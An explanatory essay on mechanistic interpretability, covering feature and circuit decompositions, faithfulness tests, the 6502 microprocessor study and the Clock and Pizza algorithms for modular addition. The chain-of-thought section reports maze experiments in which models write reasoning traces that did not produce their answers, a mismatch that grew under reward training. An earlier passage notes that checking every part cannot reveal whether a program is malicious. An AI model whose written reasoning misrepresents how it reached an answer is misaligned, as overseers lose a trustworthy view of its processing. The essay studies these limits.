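# Can a language model's processing be broken into steps that still do not explain its behaviour?

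## What counts as a step in a language model, and what counts as insight?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one fragment at a time. Developers choose the layout of its neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, but they don't write its rules by hand. Instead, a training procedure adjusts the network's weights, or parameters, until its continuations match a very large body of text. These weights are numbers, and there may be billions of them. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to determine from the weights how a trained model works.

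In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "calc: 36+59=", and the model answered 95. Anthropic holds the weights, so its staff could in principle write down every multiplication and addition that led to that answer. The list would run to billions of computations for every word, according to the company's post *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. It would be complete, but such numbers "don't add up to an explanation", in the words of Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*. The list would be nearly useless to someone who wanted to know whether the model can do 36+58, or what would have to change inside it for the answer to come out as 94.

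A fuller account of the answer 95 would identify the parts of the computation that matter, what each contributes, and how the contributions combine to favour 95 over 94 or 105. That account depends on how we divide the model into parts. A decomposition describes a model as parts that together reproduce, exactly or approximately, what it computes, and a step is one part's contribution.

### One pass through a transformer

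Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the network design behind most language models. A separate routine first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or special characters. The model then looks up a vector for each token, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. This vector serves as a running record for the token's position in the text, and each layer reads the record and adds to it.

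Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. A head computes a weight for each position it can draw on, with the weights summing to one, and then adds a weighted sum of transformed vectors from those positions to the current position. This is how information about 36 and 59 can reach the "=" sign, where the model has to produce the answer.

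MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron) work on each position separately, using neurons. A neuron multiplies every number in the incoming vector x by a weight of its own, sums the products and, in the simplest design, turns a negative result into zero:

a = max(0, w·x + b)

Here w holds the neuron's weights, b is a constant, and a is the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds a fixed output vector, scaled by a, to the running record.

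After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The probability of a token is e raised to its logit, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. If the logit for "95" is two higher than the logit for "94", then "95" is about 7.4 times as probable. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole pass again.

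### Levels of description

At the lowest level, a step is a single multiplication. In an MLP layer of fairly ordinary size, where vectors of 4,096 numbers feed 16,384 neurons, computing the neurons' inputs alone takes about 67 million multiplications per token position. This decomposition is exact, but no single multiplication means anything in isolation.

Neurons and attention heads have been disappointing candidates for steps, even though the architecture already supplies them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, describes both as polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron or head responds to several unrelated kinds of input and so doesn't match any one thing the model represents. Researchers suspect that this is partly due to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and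 has to spread each concept over many of them.

This is why much recent work uses features. A feature is a pattern in a model's internal activity that researchers treat as standing for something, such as "the sum ends in 5". Lindsey and colleagues themselves call the notion fuzzy. To find features, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLP layers. The training penalised the squared error of the reconstruction, and it also penalised feature activity so that only a few features would be active at once. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Such a decomposition is approximate, and sometimes the approximation is rough. When the team replaced the MLP layers of a smaller, 18-layer model with features, the most likely next token stayed the same for half the prompts in a test set that excluded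 the easiest ones.

Features act on one another in circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and their connections that carries out a particular task. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when it has to complete a sentence with the capital of the state containing Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues traced a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". A more direct path from Dallas to Austin runs alongside it. *ADAG* (2026), a paper on automating the description of circuits, reports that other researchers have found very similar two-stage circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

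At the coarsest level of description, a whole pass through a model may amount to a named algorithm. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, trained a two-layer transformer to judge whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables could be made true by some assignment of true and false to its variables. It was right on 99.76% of test formulas. On their account, the first layer parses the formula into clauses and the second evaluates it under different assignments. This description divides the pass into two steps, while counting each multiplication as a step would give more than ten million.

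The number of steps a language model takes depends on what kind of step is meant, and no level of description is the correct one in the abstract. The model produces the answer 95 through a vast number of multiplications. At the level of features, it produces the same answer by roughly estimating the sum and, in parallel, calculating its last digit.

### Checking a proposed account

A label on a feature is a guess until researchers test it by intervening in the model. One such test is ablation, which means removing a component, or replacing its activity with an average, to see what behaviour changes. The results can make a component look more or less important than it is. Quanta Magazine reports that models may contain several independent clusters of components that do the same job, and that when researchers switch one part off, other parts sometimes take over its function. An ablation with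 no visible effect therefore doesn't show that the component was doing nothing.

Activation patching means replacing a component's activity on one input with its activity on another, to test its causal role. Lindsey and colleagues used a similar method on features. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". In some other swaps, they had to activate the new features more strongly, notably when those features did not represent a US state. The swaps are better evidence for an intermediate "state" step than any label could be, but the need for stronger activation suggests that the step may represent something narrower than "any region with a capital".

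Faithfulness is how far a proposed explanation or circuit reproduces the behaviour of the full model. Matching outputs is too weak a test on its own. For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a replacement model by adding a correction for whatever their features miss and holding the attention patterns fixed. Its outputs match the original's exactly by construction, but it may still compute them differently. They therefore also measure what they call mechanistic faithfulness, which is how similarly the two models respond to perturbations.

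Palumbo and colleagues set out a stricter standard. They cut the network and the explanation into the same number of parts and require four things, each with a probability of at least 1 − ε over the inputs:

- each step of the explanation, given the network's true state, yields what the network's own part yields;
- the explanation, run from the start, agrees with the network's internal state after every step;
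- putting any single step of the explanation into the network leaves the final output unchanged;
- putting any opening run of steps into the network leaves the final output unchanged.

Checking steps one at a time is not enough because errors can accumulate. If ten steps are each right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, all ten are right only about 90% of the time. The same paper deliberately leaves open whether a person can read the explanation, which it describes as subjective and specific to the domain.

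### Four tests of insight

That open question is the important one here, because a perfectly faithful account of a model, such as a copy of it, can be worthless to a reader. Insight is what a person gains from a decomposition beyond the record of the computation, and there are four ways to test for it.

1. Prediction: with the account in hand, a person can say what the model will do on inputs that nobody has tried.
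2. Intervention: the person can say which change inside the model will change which behaviour.
3. Brevity: the account is much shorter than the computation.
4. Reasons: the person can say why the method gives right answers where it does, and wrong ones where it doesn't.

Sharkey and colleagues use a working definition of understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach practical goals such as controlling it. Usefully, experiments can settle whether someone has this ability. However, the definition does not require the knowledge to be short or to include why the mechanism works.

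A description of a model can easily pass some of these tests and fail others. The weights predict everything the model does if a computer runs them, and a researcher can find the effect of any edit by making it and running them again, but they are not brief and give no reasons. "The model adds correctly" is brief and predicts well as long as it stays true, but it identifies nothing inside the model to intervene on and is no help when the model first gives a wrong answer.

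Attribution graphs, the diagrams in which Ameisen and colleagues record how features influence one another on a prompt, do fairly well on intervention, since perturbing the features mostly has the effects that the graph implies, with some deviations. They do less well on brevity, because even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and gives up about a fifth of the behaviour explained. What remains often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, which the team considers too much to interpret at once. The Dallas–Texas–Austin diagram is simple because people grouped features by hand and discarded still more detail. Each graph also covers a single prompt, so it gives limited help with untried ones. Lindsey and colleagues estimate, by their own judgement rather than a fixed criterion, that their graphs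 gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Finding where something happens in a model may not tell researchers how to control it. Quanta Magazine notes that researchers can have strong evidence that one part of a model stores a concept, yet change the model's knowledge of that concept by editing a different part.

The test of reasons can fail when the other three succeed. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes a model that estimated pneumonia patients' risk of death and assigned a lower risk to those who also had asthma. The rule fits in a sentence, and anyone can predict its effect on a new patient and what would happen if it were removed. The model learned this rule because patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment, which they would have lost if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed care urgently.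 Dissecting the model would not reveal that earlier treatment, because it is a fact about the hospital. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, draw the general lesson that explaining why a model has the rules it does requires looking into how people developed it. For addition, by contrast, the rules of arithmetic are enough to show why a method works.

### Unlike a person, or beyond a person

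Lipton separates two properties that people conflate when they call a model transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and parameters and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Lipton grants that "reasonable" is subjective, but human capacity is so limited that the dispute covers only a few orders of magnitude. So no type of model is inherently interpretable. A linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Decomposability also has a weakness, because the meaning of a part can change with what else the model includes. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also accounts for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

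Selbst and Barocas consider the ability to simulate a model a minimum form of understanding, which doesn't explain why the model behaves as it does. They call a model inscrutable when its rules are so many, so complex and so entangled that nobody can simulate it. They call a model nonintuitive when people can see which relationship it relies on but can't find a sensible story to account for it. They borrow an example from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagined marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people by the fruit they eat at breakfast. The rule is very easy to follow, but it is hard to see why the fruit someone eats would predict which shoes they would buy.

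Similarly, a procedure can be unlike a person's without being impossible for people to understand. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise a fish by the fingers of the fisherman holding it. Nobody identifies fish that way, but the procedure is easy to grasp and passes the tests rather well. We would expect such a model to do worse on a fish lying on a plate, and we can explain that the procedure works because people often photograph fish being held. A procedure unlike a person's may even become intuitive once someone shows why it works.

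The fact that a feature has no equivalent in human thought doesn't show that it can't be described. Selbst and Barocas make this inference in a footnote, where they suggest that some features a network invents defy description because they have no equivalent in human cognition. English has no word for "the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9", but that phrase describes the feature completely. Other features might still resist every phrase anyone tries.

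Conversely, a model can have familiar parts and an unintelligible whole, even if it is far simpler than a transformer. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, examines linear models and decision trees, the two kinds that textbooks present as easy to understand. He asks only what function a model computes, not how it does so or why the function suits the world. On his account, a person grasps the function to the extent that they can, for instance, visualise it, reason from its form or anticipate how its output changes with its input. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so its behaviour at one point shows how it behaves everywhere. But with enough inputs, a person may lose the overall picture while still understanding perfectly how linear models work. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, and doctors are said to like trees because the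 questions resemble their own thinking. However, a tree's behaviour in one region of its inputs reveals nothing about its behaviour in the next. A tree that grows without limit can fit any finite set of data exactly, including data from functions that nobody can grasp, even though each question remains as simple as before.

Small trees, on the other hand, are easy to understand even though their outputs change abruptly and may both rise and fall as an input increases. Selbst and Barocas list these properties among the sources of inscrutability. Räz concludes that interpretability comes in degrees and that no single mathematical property guarantees it. It tends to fall as a model takes more inputs, as the model grows larger, as its response to any one input curves more sharply, or as its inputs interact in more complicated ways. A gain on one of these counts can offset a loss on another, but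 deep neural networks do badly on all four.

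## Does understanding every part mean understanding the whole?

If the parts are single multiplications and additions, a person can understand every one of them and still not know why a language model behaves as it does. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 8 billion weights. For each token, it multiplies nearly every weight by some number and adds the product to a running total, which makes roughly 16 billion operations. Anyone who can do arithmetic could check any one of these operations, but checking all of them for a single token, at one per second without stopping, would take about 500 years.

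After 500 years, the checker would know that the computer had made no mistakes in producing one token. They would have learned no general fact about the model, and they would have to start again for the next prompt. An answer of 300 tokens would take about 150,000 years. If 8 billion people took one weight each, they could do the arithmetic quickly, but none of them would know why the model answered as it did.

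### From transistors to larger parts

Some AI safety researchers have turned this observation into a general argument that interpretability is not composable. It has four premises:

1. A person can understand a transistor. In the usual type, a high voltage on one terminal, the gate, lets current flow between two others, and a low voltage stops it.
2. The same person can understand how to wire transistors into a processor and a memory.
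3. They can understand how to write machine code for that processor, and how to write a compiler, which translates a language such as Python into machine code.
4. They can understand how to write Python code that sets up, trains and runs a neural network.

A person can understand all the low-level pieces of a trained network and how they connect without understanding what goes on inside the network. So people who connect parts they understand, in a way they understand, may not understand the result.

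The same reasoning applies to safety. A logic gate is a small group of transistors that computes something simple, such as whether two inputs are both on. An overseer could watch every gate while a program runs and confirm that each one worked correctly. This would reveal almost nothing about whether the program was stealing passwords, because the gates also work correctly in a malicious program.

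Transistors are understandable, but nobody claims that this makes AI systems understandable. Some people do propose dividing a network into thousands of small circuits and hiring, for example, ten thousand researchers to interpret one each. One objection is that combining the ten thousand reports would be the hard part, and would get harder as the number of circuits grew. Ten thousand circuits form almost 50 million pairs, and some behaviour may depend on larger groups.

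The transistor example refutes the claim that understandable parts always make an understandable whole, since one counterexample is enough. It is less clear how far the example applies to features and circuits. A transistor does the same job whether the computer is running a language model or a spreadsheet, so a description of it contains nothing about what a particular model has learned. But a feature for Texas is learned in training, and someone who knows that it exists, and that suppressing it changes the model's answer about Dallas, already knows a little about how that model behaves.

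Engineers understand processors as wholes, even though a processor may contain billions of transistors, and the people who write compilers understand compilers. Understanding the parts fails to give an understanding of the whole only at the last stage, the trained network, where a training procedure sets the weights and no person decides what any of them is for. The small size of the parts therefore can't fully explain this failure. A processor's designers had to arrange its parts in a way they could keep track of, but a network can be trained without any such arrangement.

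One reply to the argument is that people can choose to assemble understandable pieces into an understandable system, and often do. Examples include chip factories with billions of components, the Linux kernel with its tens of millions of lines of code, and military operations that involve millions of people. On this view, making the whole understandable is mostly a matter of organising a large enough engineering project.

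However, our understanding of such systems has limits. A programmer can explain how Linux divides up its work without being able to guarantee that it has no security holes. People also built all of these systems piece by piece, so they are better evidence about how someone might build an understandable AI system than about whether anyone can understand an existing one. The reply includes the concession that equally powerful systems that nobody understands may be much easier to build.

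Another reply is that parts combine well when there are few of them and they have good interfaces. An interface is the set of ways in which one part can affect another. A programmer who uses a sorting routine only needs to know that it returns a list in order. If the routine also changed an unrelated setting whenever the list was long, the description "sorts a list" would be correct but would mislead the programmer about the whole program. Defenders of the original argument accept this but doubt that good interfaces are easy to get. They consider even ordinary language a poor interface, because clients often fail to convey to a seller what they want even though both know what the words mean.

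For a language model, the question is then whether its features affect one another in a few orderly ways or in many odd ones, which experiments can help answer. The results described so far are mixed. Replacing Texas with California had the expected effect on the answer, but the graph for a single short prompt often still has tens of thousands of connections after pruning.

We can also understand a whole without understanding its parts. Scientists worked out how the pressure of a gas depends on its volume and temperature before they knew much about molecules. For some purposes, we need to know which properties remain when huge numbers of parts act together, and describing each part may add little to that.

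### A chip whose every transistor is known

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether popular methods for analysing brain data would reveal how a simple processor works. They had perfect data about the processor's parts and knew in advance what a good account of the whole looks like. They chose the MOS 6502, which powered the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. The Visual6502 team had already photographed the chip's silicon and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors accurately enough for a simulated chip to run old games. Jonas and Kording simulated the opening seconds of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and recorded the state of every transistor.

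Computer science students learn how such a processor works. It fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, which switches on the units it needs. An instruction might tell the arithmetic unit to add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores inside the chip. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. The researchers hoped their methods would lead them towards this description.

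"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" began with lesions, the neuroscientist's version of ablation. The study forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. For 1,565 transistors, this made no difference. For 1,560, it stopped all three games, for 200 it stopped two, and for 186 it stopped exactly one. Those 186 transistors belong to simple circuits such as adders, which one game needed during start-up and another didn't, but somebody who knew nothing about processors might conclude that some of them are specific to Donkey Kong. The lesions show how to stop one game while sparing the others, so they pass the test of intervention for that narrow purpose. But they are unlikely to help anyone predict which transistors a fourth game would need.

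The other methods also found real patterns without finding the organisation of the chip:

- The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but none of the five that the paper displays had a direct role in setting it.
- An algorithm that groups transistors by their connections found several "types" in a chip that has only one physical type. Some groups did match a function, such as holding a stored value.
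- A statistical test for influence between regions correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip collects results. In Pitfall, it missed the influence in the opposite direction.
- When the researchers boiled down the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, one of these followed the chip's clock and another followed its switching between reading and writing memory.

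Nobody could work out from these findings that the chip executes a list of instructions. Jonas and Kording knew every part and connection in the chip and could break any of them, but they conclude that their results "stayed well short" of a satisfying understanding.

Engineers do understand this chip, so the study is evidence that complete information about the parts isn't enough to understand the whole, not that some systems are beyond us. Jonas and Kording suggest that the effect of each lesion would have been easier to interpret if they had made the chip repeat one operation. They add that with a theory that processors contain adders, they would have known what to look for, and that methods that search for parts within parts might have recovered the hierarchy. They also acknowledge that they applied standard tools naively, to the start-up of only three games, which they could not play.

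Interpretability researchers can write whatever prompts they like, including a thousand sums that differ by one digit, which is an advantage. But they have no textbook on the inner workings of a language model, so they might not notice that a finding is as superficial as the Donkey Kong transistor. Even the textbook account of the 6502 does not explain Donkey Kong, because the rules of the game are in the program that the chip runs, and the same chip runs all three games.

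### Written steps that do not lead to the answer

Many recent language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text appears to break the model's processing into steps that a person can easily follow, but the steps explain the answer only if they led to it. This is hard to check in a large model, whose reasoning may run to many pages of ambiguous prose. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, therefore trained smaller models to write steps that a program can verify.

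The models had to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. A standard search method called A* does this by keeping a list of cells to explore and giving each one a score:

f = g + h

Here g is the number of moves from the start to the cell, and h is the number of moves that would remain if there were no walls. The search repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest score, marks it as closed and adds its free neighbours to the list, until it reaches the goal. Each entry in the written trace records whether the search added or closed a cell, along with the cell's position, g and h. The checking program replays the trace and flags any illegal entry, such as an attempt to explore a wall.

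The researchers trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes generated by Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops. One model saw only mazes and correct paths. Another also saw the correct A* trace before each path. A third saw a trace from a different maze, followed by the correct path for the given maze. They tested each model on 1,000 mazes of each kind, and the percentages solved are below.

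| How the test mazes were made | Paths only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson's algorithm, as in training | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Kruskal's algorithm, no loops | 6.9 | 83.2 | 85.0 |
| Depth-first search, long corridors | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Drunkard's walk, open caves | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |

The irrelevant traces helped about as much as the correct ones. When the team trained new models on mazes that can contain loops, the swapped-trace model solved 89.1% of new mazes of that kind, compared with 56.2% for the correct-trace model. None of the swapped-trace model's own traces was valid. It would write out a search that belonged to a different maze and then give a correct path through the one it had been given, so it did not find the path by the search it wrote out.

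With correct traces, the steps and answers matched more closely, but not perfectly. On mazes like those in its training set, the Wilson model wrote a valid trace before 97.7% of its correct paths. But across all the test sets, about 8% of its responses contained a legal trace and then gave a different path from the one the trace had found. In a separate experiment, a model trained on traces of up to 3,500 tokens solved only 16.2% of mazes that needed traces of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and barely half of those correct paths came after a valid trace.

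Valmeekam and colleagues report that a model trained on Wilson mazes solved only 5 of 100 open grids, and that it often kept writing until it reached its length limit. A* solves open grids easily, so a reader who took these traces as evidence for the brief explanation that the model runs A* would wrongly expect the model to solve them too.

Further training that rewarded correct answers widened the gap. For the model trained on correct traces of mazes with loops, accuracy on similar mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct paths that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

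It is unclear why a trace from the wrong maze helps at all. The team speculates that the extra tokens work like an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not a person can understand it. Each extra token also gives the model another pass, which can draw on what earlier passes computed. In a smaller training set, accuracy first fell as the team swapped more of the traces, then recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. They take this as a sign that the traces' consistency matters more than their correctness.

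The result may not hold everywhere. In an appendix, the team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a larger model already trained on general text. On depth-first mazes, it solved 99.3% after training on correct traces, 76.6% after swapped traces and 78.2% after training on paths alone. The team calls its findings on this model largely consistent with the main experiment, but on these mazes only correct traces improved on training with paths alone. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) repeats the set-up with grade-school mathematics. As problems required more operations, the swapped-trace model's accuracy fell sharply behind that of models trained on correct traces. So the content of the steps matters for some tasks and models.

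*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), from the group behind the maze study, argues that people should stop treating such text as thought. The group's experiments support a narrower conclusion, stated in the maze paper, that the text can have a meaning people understand but doesn't need one to help. A readable chain of steps followed by a correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the steps produced the answer. To find out, researchers have to change the steps and see whether the answer changes accordingly.

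### What the parts need besides descriptions

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) try to define when descriptions of a model's parts explain the whole model. If researchers divide a model into parts that don't recombine properly, they can describe every part correctly and still learn little about the model's overall behaviour. The paper's framework comes from category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures map onto one another.

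The framework separates a model's wiring, meaning what parts there are and which feeds into which, from the functions that the parts compute. There are then two ways to arrive at a description. We can label the parts and combine the labels as the wiring dictates, or we can look at what the parts actually compute and describe that. The two descriptions have to agree:

I_S = I_C ∘ ·

Here · maps each piece of the wiring to the function it computes, I_C maps functions to descriptions in human terms, and I_S maps pieces of the wiring directly to such descriptions.

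For example, suppose a model has one part that doubles a number and another that adds three. If we think the doubling comes first, we expect the model to turn 5 into 13. If it produces 16 instead, our labels for both parts may still be right, but we have the order wrong. The requirement also rules out labels that nobody has checked against what a part does, and accounts of a model's behaviour that have no connection to its parts. The swapped maze traces would fail the requirement because their steps form a path through the wrong maze.

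Agreement with the facts is not enough, because we could correctly label every part "a mathematical function" without explaining anything. Gauderis and colleagues therefore add a condition they call compositional faithfulness, which requires the description of each part to be detailed enough for someone to rebuild what that part computes, to within a tolerance ε. They argue that a reader who can rebuild every part can also recover the behaviour of the whole by putting the parts together.

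This is certain only if the rebuilding is exact, because errors accumulate here too. Suppose we describe a part as doubling its input when it really multiplies it by 2.01, an error of half a percent. With a hundred such parts in a row, the true output is about 65% higher than we predicted, so we still have to test the whole.

Researchers using current methods must also choose whether a replacement should match the original model component by component or only as a whole. If they replace each component separately, they can say what each replacement stands for, but they can't capture a pattern spread across several components. A replacement that only has to behave like the original as a whole can capture such patterns, but some of its parts may not correspond to anything in particular in the original. According to Gauderis and colleagues, attribution graphs use the second approach, so any claim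 about a specific component needs a further assumption.

Many decompositions may satisfy these conditions, and the framework prefers the one with the shortest total description, measured in bits:

L = L(D) + Σ L(f) + L_int

L(D) is the length of the description of the wiring, the sum adds the lengths of the descriptions of what each part f computes, and L_int is the length of the description relating those computations to concepts a person has.

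The paper works out the first two terms for a small classifier that uses 64 input features to identify which of two animals it is given and which of two colours that animal is. The calculation counts 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each part or connection. As a single block with 256 weights, the classifier takes 2,096 bits to describe. A version in which the animal and colour decisions share an intermediate part has 208 weights and more connections, and takes 1,824 bits. If the colour decision stops using the shared part, which it doesn't need, the total falls to 1,744 bits. This shortest version is also the easiest to understand, because a person can study how the classifier recognises colours without thinking about animals.

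The measure helps to explain why the transistor and the single multiplication are poor places to stop dividing a system. Cutting a part into smaller parts makes each one simpler to describe, but it also adds connections between parts. At some point, the added connections complicate the description more than the smaller parts simplify it, and a reader can no longer work out how all the parts interact.

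A shorter description can still be harder to read, for instance if it relies on parts that compute something no one has a concept for. The reduction in the first two terms has to outweigh any increase in L_int, which depends on the reader's goals and knowledge. The paper offers no general way to calculate L_int and instead suggests a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures people tend to find easy, such as sparse connections. This works to the extent that we have guessed correctly what people find easy. Gauderis and colleagues also point out that standard measures of description length assume a reader with unlimited computing power, which is a bad model of a human being. At 8 bits per weight, a network with 432 parameters needs fewer than 3,500 bits for its weights, and even a network that small can be hard to explain.

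## Can an algorithm no person would use be understood completely?

A larger network can be easier to explain than a smaller one. One of the best understood neural networks is a transformer that adds numbers using sines and cosines. It has roughly 226,000 weights, about 500 times as many as a network with 432 weights. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out its method from the weights, then tested their account by removing parts of the network.

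### Adding on a circle

The network does modular addition, which means adding two numbers, dividing the sum by a fixed number called the modulus, and keeping only the remainder. Clocks use a modulus of 12. Eight hours after 7 o'clock is 3 o'clock, because 15 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 3.

Nanda and colleagues chose a modulus of 113. Their network reads two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign, and gives a logit to each of the 113 possible answers. Each number is a separate token, so nothing in the input shows that 58 comes after 57. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and the network trained on 30% of them. It has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons.

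A person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the result was 113 or more. The network instead treats each number as an angle. On a clock face, where each hour is 30 degrees, 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240 degrees. They add up to 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock.

The network doesn't store the angles themselves. It stores their cosines and sines, which on a clock face give a point's height above the centre and its distance to the right. To add two angles in this form, it needs two identities from school trigonometry:

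cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = cos(w(a+b))

sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb) = sin(w(a+b))

Here a and b are the two numbers, and w is the angle between one number and the next. For 7 and 8 on the clock, the first line gives (−0.866)(−0.5) − (−0.5)(−0.866) = 0, and the second gives (−0.5)(−0.5) + (−0.866)(−0.866) = 1. A point at height 0 and distance 1 to the right is at 3 o'clock. No separate step is needed to find the remainder, because a full turn changes neither the sine nor the cosine.

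The network then compares the result with every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a+b−c))

The logit for c is proportional to this quantity, which is at its maximum, 1, when c is the right answer. On the clock, the right answer, 3, scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

### Why one circle is not enough

With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only about 3.2 degrees apart. If w = 2π/113, the right answer scores 1 and the answer next to it scores 0.9985. The network would have to multiply all its scores by nearly 1,300 to make the right answer 7.4 times as probable as its neighbour. Training discourages this through weight decay, which constantly pushes the weights to be smaller.

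The network can also go round the circle faster, with w = 2πk/113, where the whole number k is the frequency. At frequency 14, neighbours are about 45 degrees apart and easy to distinguish. But a candidate 8 away from the right answer is 14 × 8 = 112 places round the circle from it, one place short of a full turn, so it also scores 0.9985. Because 113 is prime, every frequency puts the same 113 points in a different order, and some wrong answer always scores only 0.0015 less than the right one.

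But the wrong answers that score highest differ between frequencies. At frequency 35, the candidate 8 away scores −0.99, so adding its scores at the two frequencies rules it out. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied adds up the scores at five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than about 2.6.

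### Evidence that the network works this way

Nanda and colleagues first looked for waves in the weights, using the Fourier transform, which splits a sequence of numbers into waves of different frequencies. The vectors for the 113 numbers could contain 56 frequencies, but only six had a sizeable presence, and later parts of the network used five of these. In 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in activity.

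They also found the products that the identities require. One direction in the MLP layer's activity carried 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb) at frequency 14, and the two coefficients would be equal in size in a perfect match. The network has about 1.4 million logits, one for each combination of input pair and candidate answer, and a sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of their variance.

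The waves in the weights might have been a by-product of some other method, so the team removed parts of the network's computation and measured the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so what their account leaves out was mostly noise. When they removed the ten directions in the MLP layer's activity that carry the sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than random guessing.

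Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, used the same method with three or four frequencies each. The frequencies differed between networks, so we cannot predict from the algorithm alone which ones a new network will use.

The account also revealed something about training that was not visible in the network's answers. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on new pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked it with two measures. The restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies are kept, and the excluded loss is its loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed.

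For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its examples and did not use the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the restricted loss began to fall and the excluded loss rose, showing that the network was already building the circular method, although its loss on new pairs was still high and had barely changed. Weight decay then removed what the network had memorised, and its accuracy on new pairs jumped.

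Nanda and colleagues worked out these measures after training, because the measures rely on the frequencies of the finished network. They also acknowledge that they can't predict when the jump will come.

### A second algorithm, and where it is weak

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this method the Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza* and reported that similar networks often use another method, the Pizza. They used a modulus of 59. Some of their networks had ordinary attention, and others had constant attention, which mixes the two numbers in the same way regardless of their values.

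The Clock has to multiply one input by another. Ordinary attention can help, because a head multiplies a vector by a weight and both can depend on the input. Constant attention can't help with the multiplication, but it can easily average the two input vectors, which is the Pizza's first step.

On a clock face, the midpoint between 7 and 8 is just inside the rim, at 225 degrees. Doubling this angle gives 450 degrees, which is equivalent to 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. The midpoint between 1 and 2 is on the opposite side, at 45 degrees, and doubling that also gives 90 degrees, which is correct because 1 and 2 also make 3. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which pair of opposite pizza slices the midpoint is in.

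In symbols, the midpoint is

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

To double the angle, the network can use absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Neurons that turn negative numbers into zero can easily produce absolute values: one neuron passes on x when it is positive, another passes on −x when that is positive, and the sum is |x|. The resulting logit is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

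The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the Clock's formula. The distance shrinks as the two numbers move apart on the circle. On the clock, it is 0.97 for 7 and 8 and zero for 1 and 7, which are opposite each other and so have their midpoint at the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so the network can't distinguish this pair from 1 and 7, even though their sums are 10 and 8.

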